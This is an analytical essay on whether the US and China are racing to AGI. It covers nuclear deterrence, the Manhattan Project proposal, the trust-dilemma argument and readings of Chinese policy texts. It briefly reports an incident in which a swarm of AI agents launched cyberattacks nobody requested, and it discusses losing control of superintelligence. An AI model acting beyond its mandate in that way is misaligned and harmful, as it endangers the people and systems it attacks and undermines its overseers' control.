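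Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he says Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead is dangerous without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter in war. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he questions the assumption that the United States would still control it.

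### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to give any country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now a nuclear-armed country can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it.

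To overcome nuclear deterrence, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or move missile submarines into large lakes. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first does not justify panic.

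Hawks had considered the nuclear objection before Fearon wrote. Aschenbrenner imagined sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage launch sites, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amodei, who answers the objection without naming Fearon, adds cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches and attempts to manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. He also suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that all this may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

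Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Fearon argues that an attacker couldn't be confident that a disarming strike would succeed, while Amodei argues that a defender couldn't be confident that it would fail, and both can be right. Amodei and Aschenbrenner list many things that AI might do, but an attacker would need nearly all of them to work at once, on the first attempt.

Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything physics allows. He compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI were that powerful, he argues, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

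Fearon has the better case on whether China would deliberately strike the United States. The United States has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and Chinese leaders would risk losing their own cities if an untested plan failed. But deterrence protects a country's survival much better than it protects distant interests. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent cares less about, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A hawk who worries mainly about Taiwan can therefore accept most of Fearon's argument.

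Leaders might also act on a fear that Fearon considers unfounded. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a government could attack a rival's AGI project because it believed the rival would soon be able to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears, even if mistaken, could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up these ideas. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. Rendall and colleagues record that it proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest defence priority.

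Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. The commission's report described China's progress and heavy state support in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. This was good evidence that Beijing wanted to be strong in new technologies, but it did not show whether China was racing to AGI or pursuing an ordinary industrial policy.

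The journalist Garrison Lovely made that objection within days, in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He argued that the commission had recommended a race without showing that the Chinese government was in one, and that the proposal could help start one. His criticism of the evidence was sound. It does not refute the case for an American project, since someone who accepts the argument from stakes would want one even without proof of a race. But the commission told the public that China was already racing, and that claim needs evidence about China.

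The commission's 2025 report focused its most prominent technology goal on quantum rather than AI, urging Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal.

### Why some hawks reject the project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, has three authors whom few would call doves. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with American military contracts. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest, and they reject a Manhattan Project for that reason.

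Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival would act if it believed it was about to lose everything. An American project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. China could respond with a crash programme of its own, or it could attack the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both countries from a bid for dominance. They also want tighter control of chips and models to keep them from terrorists, and more chip and drone production in the United States.

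Aschenbrenner also saw the danger of sabotage. He expected strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it pulled ahead, and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid desperate attacks. He would make that offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would then accept limits on weapons in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the danger of that moment, when China would have the most reason to attack.

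Their own plan has a similar weakness. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each country can tell how close the other is to AI dominance and can stop it in time. A country that believed it could hide its progress might race anyway. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, which weakens threats to retaliate, according to Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection. Still, their objection to the commission is convincing, because anyone who thinks an AI lead would be worth almost any risk to Washington should expect Beijing to think the same.

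### Where the hawks stood in late 2026

Amodei now supports slowing AI development, but he hasn't changed his mind about China. In January 2026 he thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). In June two of his colleagues at Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work (Quartz, 2026). By early September Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was hoping for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

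Amodei's own call followed on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then setting common limits among democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

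In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Days later he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he welcomed the new incident channel with Beijing and called for more coordination on safety.

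Amodei's position is coherent if chip controls keep China far enough behind that the United States can slow down safely. But Beijing would have to cooperate on safety while Washington worked to keep it behind, which is a lot to expect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, and offer to give up that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. Salib would therefore use restrictions as a bargaining chip, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks.

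Other hawks want no slowdown at all. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's posts about winning.

The Trump administration usually means something different by "winning" than Aschenbrenner does. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, aimed for global dominance in AI and said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to friendly countries and stricter enforcement of chip controls.

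Selling some chips to China can look like progress if winning means having the most customers, but it helps China if winning means reaching superintelligence first. Amodei compared such sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The administration has acted on both ideas, first approving H200 sales and later adding new curbs. It has also moved somewhat towards the safety camp at home. Amodei notes that its White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

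### What hawks should expect China to do

Aschenbrenner predicted that China would build more and larger data centres than the United States, helped by its speed in adding power plants, and would steal algorithms or whole models from American laboratories. A country seeking dominance might do both, but so might one that only wanted its companies to catch up.

A government that expected AGI to be decisive should go further. It would concentrate scarce chips and leading researchers in one project or a few, even if factories and ordinary businesses had to wait for chips. It would also stop its companies from releasing their best models with open weights, which let anyone use them, including the Pentagon. If, as Doshi argues, China's ambition to displace the United States is decades older than the chip controls, its effort should continue at full strength even if Washington relaxes them.

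Hawks should expect Beijing to accept dialogues and emergency channels, which require few concessions, and to resist inspections of its largest data centres. Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could last in a close race, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead. A Chinese refusal to accept permanent second place would be weak evidence that China seeks dominance, since a government acting out of fear would also refuse. A refusal to accept equal limits that both countries could verify would be stronger evidence.

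Aschenbrenner also expected the party to "wake up" to AGI and launch the Chinese effort as AI began to automate software engineering and companies spent enormous sums on computing. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. If Aschenbrenner was right about how Beijing would react, signs of a national push for AGI should already be appearing.

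## Why do doves doubt that China is racing for dominance?

Doves have looked for a national push for AGI in China and say they haven't found one. Many conclude that China is instead competing mainly to spread AI through its economy. Some add that the idea of a race is largely American, and that acting on it could push China into racing. A separate argument is that racing to superintelligence would be self-defeating even if China were determined to win. These claims need different evidence, and news from China in late 2026 has weakened part of the case about Chinese aims but has done much less to weaken the case against racing.

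### A contest over adoption

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, on winning users and on putting AI into physical products. American companies, by contrast, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI.

Efficiency matters to Chinese developers because they have fewer chips than their American rivals. Many of their models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and store them as less precise numbers to save memory. DeepSeek's V3.2 also compares each word with only part of the preceding text. Chan says it nearly matched two leading American models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. He accepts that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) may explain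 some of this.

Most leading Chinese companies give their models away to win users and sell services around them. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies are also expanding robotaxi services, preparing to build thousands of humanoid robots, and selling phones with assistants that can operate other apps. Government programmes encourage all of this. Together, these efforts amount to an adoption-first strategy that puts spreading AI through the economy ahead of building the most capable model.

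In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was imminent. They saw no sign of a state effort like the Manhattan Project. In April 2025 Beijing had instead passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, which would be odd if it were about to force its AI companies into such a project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the race to AGI was among American companies.

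The journalist Yi-Ling Liu writes in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. She considers centralising compute necessary for any serious state-led AGI effort.

Hawks can reply that China behaves this way because it has to. Chan partly agrees, naming chip controls and a shortage of money among the causes. But he reports that when Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI soon, and thought it would be decisive, would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing could still be preparing for a longer contest using Chinese chips, so its decision is stronger evidence against a rush to AGI than against a long-term ambition for dominance.

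China's interest in robots is also ambiguous. Liu reports that several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. If the government listens to them, it may be pursuing robots as a route to AGI as well as for industrial reasons.

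A country could also seek dominance by getting other countries to adopt its technology. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that standard, giving free Chinese models to developers from Japan to Africa is a bid to win. Chan's evidence is good reason to doubt that China is racing to AGI, but little of it bears on whether Beijing hopes to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

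Some hawks never claimed that China had already mobilised. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected mobilisation to come later, so its absence in 2025 is not evidence against his view.

### Beliefs from 2025 that no longer hold

The weakest part of the dovish case today is the claim that influential people in China think AGI is far away. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalled that experts had "for a long time" insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Even in 2025 there were exceptions. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Wu had made AGI his company's primary objective.

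By November 2026 there were more exceptions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post also reports the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

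None of this shows that the state is racing. Companies can pursue AGI without a government plan, as American ones did for years, and people can warn about an intelligence explosion without wanting to start one. But the doubts China's advisers held in 2025 are no longer good evidence of what Beijing believes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has kept his conclusion, but the support for it has changed. He worked with Liu on the research behind her 2026 article, which relies on China's planning documents, its companies' smaller budgets and its lack of centralised compute. That evidence can still hold if expectations about when AGI will arrive change, although it might soon change if the Chinese government rethinks its position. Rendall and colleagues were more guarded in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

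### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in May 2025 and came out in a book in 2026, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He objects to the claim that China is already racing for that advantage.

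In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains how the fiction could become fact. His account runs roughly like this:

1. American officials decide that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and restrict China's chips to stop it from getting there.
2. Chinese officials learn what the Americans believe, which gives them a new reason to fear an American lead.
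3. Each government concludes that the race has come down to one or two companies, and steers scarce compute towards them.
4. Those companies become targets, and neither government wants to discuss slowing down.

This is the spiral model applied to AI, and it applies even if neither government cared much about AGI at the start. Triolo thinks uncertainty would make the spiral worse, because nobody will know exactly when a system counts as AGI. A false alarm could lead one side to consider attacking the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips.

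Triolo's argument, unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's, never relied on AGI being distant. In mid-2025 he expected "exponential progress towards AGI" through 2027, and he wanted the two governments to start talking before a race developed.

Some evidence suggests that the story of an AI race affects how people reason. Thompson often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Some people who defend American strategy to him begin by saying they are not experts on China. Within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer was telling the Senate about AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*), treating one start-up's model as a sign that the United States was falling behind.

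Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect doves fear such language has.

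Hawks can point out that China's 2017 plan for world leadership in AI gave Americans cause for fear, and Liu herself dates their fears to that plan. Doves rightly answer that leading an industry is different from racing to AGI, but Beijing could hardly expect its main rival to ignore the plan's goal.

A more serious difficulty is that progress in AI might alarm or tempt Beijing even without American rhetoric. Chinese engineers can see for themselves that models now write code and assist research. If China launched a national AGI project in 2027, hawks would attribute it to Chinese ambition and doves to American pressure.

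The order of events would help to settle the matter. A Chinese push would support the doves if it followed a particular American move and eased when Washington eased, but not if it tracked advances in the technology regardless of what Washington did. The test is harder to apply because Washington has not raced consistently. Rendall and colleagues cite its repeated loosening of chip controls as evidence of this inconsistency.

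### Who gains from each reading

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies invoked a race with China to support chip controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, compares testimony, advertisements and policy submissions from 2017 to 2026 with contracts, donations and appointments from the same years.

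Most of the examples below come from her article. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the date of OpenAI's submission, in which the company also warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

| Date | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
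| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones | No limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | Trump's backing for a five-point plan |
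| March 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions in one submission to the White House | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group | The United States was in an AI race with China | Fewer state laws on AI |

An official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites. Among military suppliers in the same period, Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race idea "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

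The practice continued in 2026. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat.

All this is good evidence that companies found the story useful, but the story could still be true. Wang, for example, could want Pentagon contracts and also be right about China. However, if OpenAI would have cited China in March 2025 whether or not China was racing, its submission is not evidence either way.

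Lobbying is also a poor explanation for the most important American policy, the chip controls of October 2022. Liu traces the key work on them to officials with ties to a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT. Nvidia lost sales because of them and called chip controls "misguided". A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war" also found that government actors and policy commentators were largely responsible for the idea.

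However, belief and business interest were never fully separate. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Liu describes the commission as full of industry insiders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the Georgetown centre, had earlier given $30 million to OpenAI. The fairest reading is that many officials sincerely feared China early on, and that companies then helped to spread the fear and used it to support their own requests.

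Some companies gain from the dovish reading, most obviously Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) links the weakening political consensus behind the controls partly to technology executives who could not increase profits further under them and were looking abroad.

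China's government also has an interest in Americans accepting the dovish reading, whether or not it is racing for dominance. After the September summit, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, asked whether the two powers could compete without letting rivalry harden "into domination or permanent confrontation". *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that Chinese-linked influence operations had targeted American arguments about AI. OpenAI wants more data centres, so it benefits if people who oppose them appear to be helping Beijing. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that China seeks dominance, because a China afraid of falling behind would also like America to build more slowly.

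The writers have interests of their own. Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where she works. Her article criticises the foundation's influence on chip policy, so she probably didn't write it to please the funder.

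### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set aside the question of what China wants now. They grant the hawks' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman first warn, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, that China might attack an American project before it was finished. They think the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. China might not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would risk pausing for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't solve the problem either, because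 the American lead would disappear if China could steal the research, and China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

If the project survived, its owners might lose control of the system they had built. The abrupt progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat any army.

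Winning a race to protect democracy from the Chinese Communist Party could also end democracy in the United States. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that America had over China.

A hawk might accept all of this and still think that racing is unavoidable, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman say the situation is really a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, and will race only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

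| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Its average payoff is then 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even far from perfect inspections could make restraint sensible.

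The result depends heavily on the payoffs, and a hawk would choose different ones:

| Change to the payoffs | How sure the US must be that China will hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 8, not 2 | 33% |
| Holding back while the rival races is worth −20, not 0 | 72% |
| Racing alone is worth 12, not 2 | No level of confidence is enough |

The third row is a strong objection, because Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. The last row turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a lone winner would get. Hawks imagine a secure democracy with a commanding lead, while Katzke and Futerman imagine a country that has risked war, may not control the AI it built and may no longer be free.

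Doves can still make their case if China wants AGI. If the adoption-first account is wrong and Beijing is racing, the danger of war grows, because a government that prizes superintelligence has far more reason to attack a rival's project than one that thinks superintelligence is science fiction. The signs from late 2026 that Chinese companies take AGI seriously therefore weaken the doves' argument that China isn't racing, but strengthen their argument that a race could lead to war.

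If China is racing, the argument supports an agreement that each side can check, but not a unilateral American halt, because in a trust dilemma it is a mistake to hold back alone against a determined racer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but are less sure about war. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless, though they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that. They are more critical of Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, which requires China to wait while its deterrent disappears and Washington to care about safety once it is ahead.

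*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores a more modest approach, in which the United States reassures its adversaries that it will not use powerful AI to "trample" them. The United States would only have to decide that the ability to do so was not worth the risk of a preventive war. But a promise alone would not be credible, because the United States could make it without intending to keep it.

Verification is the weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and have few ties to the economy, which would make it easier to inspect. By late 2026 that view was much harder to defend. The companies with the most capable models also sell them to the public and use them to build their successors, so an inspector could not easily tell a commercial product from a bid for superintelligence. With a cap on all very large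 training runs, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose, but the cap would also restrict ordinary business, so each country would give up much more by agreeing to it. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

The trap also doesn't apply to many hawks, because they don't accept its first premise. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI can want the United States to stay ahead without expecting a decisive victory. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this and do not object to pursuing a general technological lead. They argue against hawks who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive victory. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect AI to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about how fast it will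 develop. They disagree about whether anyone could control the result, which is also the question that most divides hawks who expect dominance from doves who expect extinction.

Abiri uses the same method against the narrower claim that America must drop safety rules to beat China. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures from early 2025. A country that dropped its safeguards to get a few months ahead would soon lose that lead and still lack the safeguards.

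### What the dovish reading predicts

If China has an adoption-first strategy, we would expect its government to keep spreading compute among many companies and industries, to judge success by how widely factories, hospitals and schools use AI, and to keep protecting its chipmakers even when that slows its best laboratories. We would also expect it to keep supporting open-weight models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought in 2025 that this support was unlikely to fade, because the models bring China goodwill and a worldwide community of developers. If Beijing took the steps that hawks expect of a racing government, such as ending open releases, that would be strong evidence against the adoption-first account.

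Doves who fear a self-fulfilling race should expect China's effort to respond to American pressure. If they are right, China would direct its AI development more centrally after new chip controls or an American Manhattan Project for AI, and less centrally after a lasting relaxation of US pressure. A Chinese sprint that began while Washington was easing its restrictions would be strong evidence against their view.

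Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that a well-informed Chinese government would respond to an American sprint with spying, sabotage or a crash programme of its own, but would prefer equal limits if it could trust the inspections. The argument doesn't predict whether China will want superintelligence. Beijing might refuse a first offer of such limits out of distrust. If it kept refusing after Washington had opened its own largest data centres to Chinese inspectors, distrust would be a much less convincing excuse.

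## Do China's policy documents show a race to AGI?

Hawks and doves quote many of the same Chinese policy documents but read them differently. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces AGI's steady rise from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal. In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doesn't. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case.

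The national documents published up to March 2026 mostly support the Skeptic. They show that Beijing badly wants to lead in AI, but they devote little space to AGI, and none of the passages analysts quote sets a date for reaching it. Official warnings from later in 2026 are harder to interpret.

### How analysts read a Chinese policy text

How much a Chinese policy document matters depends largely on who issued it. The Politburo, a group of 24 senior party, government and military officials, publishes short summaries of its meetings, and a single clause can redirect a ministry's work. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans for ministries and provinces to carry out. City governments can spend money, but only on local projects. Essays in party journals aren't binding, though officials may read them for hints about what their superiors think.

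A plan issued by China's top leaders may still bind people only loosely. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo says five-year plans now offer "high-level guidance". Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the latest plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

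Analysts therefore check whether anything follows, such as an explanatory article in the party press, a ministry's rules or a budget. China's "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy passes this test. The campaign appeared in the government's work report for 2024, and the State Council issued a detailed plan for it in August 2025. In April 2026 the education ministry published a plan for carrying it out in education, which CSET translated as *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026).

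Omissions can also be informative, within limits. A secret AGI project would not appear in published plans, but a national push that needed help from provinces, universities and companies would be hard to organise without telling them.

### One Chinese term, three translations

The term 通用人工智能 literally means "general artificial intelligence". Translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on the context, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The state-run Economic Daily defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That describes more than a chatbot with many uses, but it doesn't require the system to match human abilities.

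William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET consider it settled that the Chinese and English terms for AGI mean the same thing. In Kuo's interview with them, *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, they conclude that "Both sides are talking the same endgame." They explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

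This is good evidence of what Chinese scientists mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what the country's leaders mean. They first used it in 2023, just after ChatGPT had shown what a general-purpose system could do. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, thinks that "general" in official plans refers to a system's range of uses, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with human intelligence.

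The translation also matters less than the length of the dispute suggests, because what officials do is more informative than the term they use for it. A government could tell scientists to explore AGI, in the full American sense, without racing to build it. A government could also fund general-purpose models for ordinary commercial reasons and end up close to AGI anyway, since American companies are trying to reach AGI by improving such models.

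### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 set goals for the whole field of AI. China was to keep pace with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*.

The Jamestown article translates the disputed words, which concern research, as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). On the hawkish reading, this made AGI a national aim in 2017, and CSET likewise says China announced in the plan that it intended to build AGI. But the Chinese can also mean general mathematical models for AI, with "general" describing the mathematics. A comment quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*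 cites an article arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation.

The Jamestown article also counts a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as a step towards AGI. In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data that a model did not see in training, so even narrow systems such as spam filters need it. The article later remarks that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" AGI by name, although the phrase it had quoted contains the exact Chinese characters for AGI. The article's argument depends on that phrase clearly referring to AGI, but its author apparently did not find it that clear.

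The 2017 plan's first English translators also disagreed about its importance. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reports that they offered three different views, including that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Later spending supports that view. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the government spent only about $300 million on a much-advertised AI "megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects. The plan is strong evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but very weak evidence that it was racing to AGI.

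### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

Five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展). It also called for a good environment for innovation and for attention to risks in the same sentence. Even ChinaTalk's Skeptic accepts that China's top leaders had not used the term "general artificial intelligence" before.

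The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that they may have been thinking only of chatbots, and cites an opinion article published a couple of months later in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. The article referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which it described as systems that can do multiple tasks. It said the technology was in its "early stages".

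The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The ministry would surely have asked for more if it had understood the Politburo to be ordering a race.

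Beijing's city government took AGI more seriously. Heide describes its plan to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, and to give local developers of large models priority access. The city called the need for compute "urgent". It also wanted research on reasoning, on alternative routes to general AI and on aligning models with human intentions. Officials interested only in chatbots and factory software would have had little reason to ask for research on alternative routes. These measures are evidence of real local interest in AGI, in a city that is home to many of China's best AI companies.

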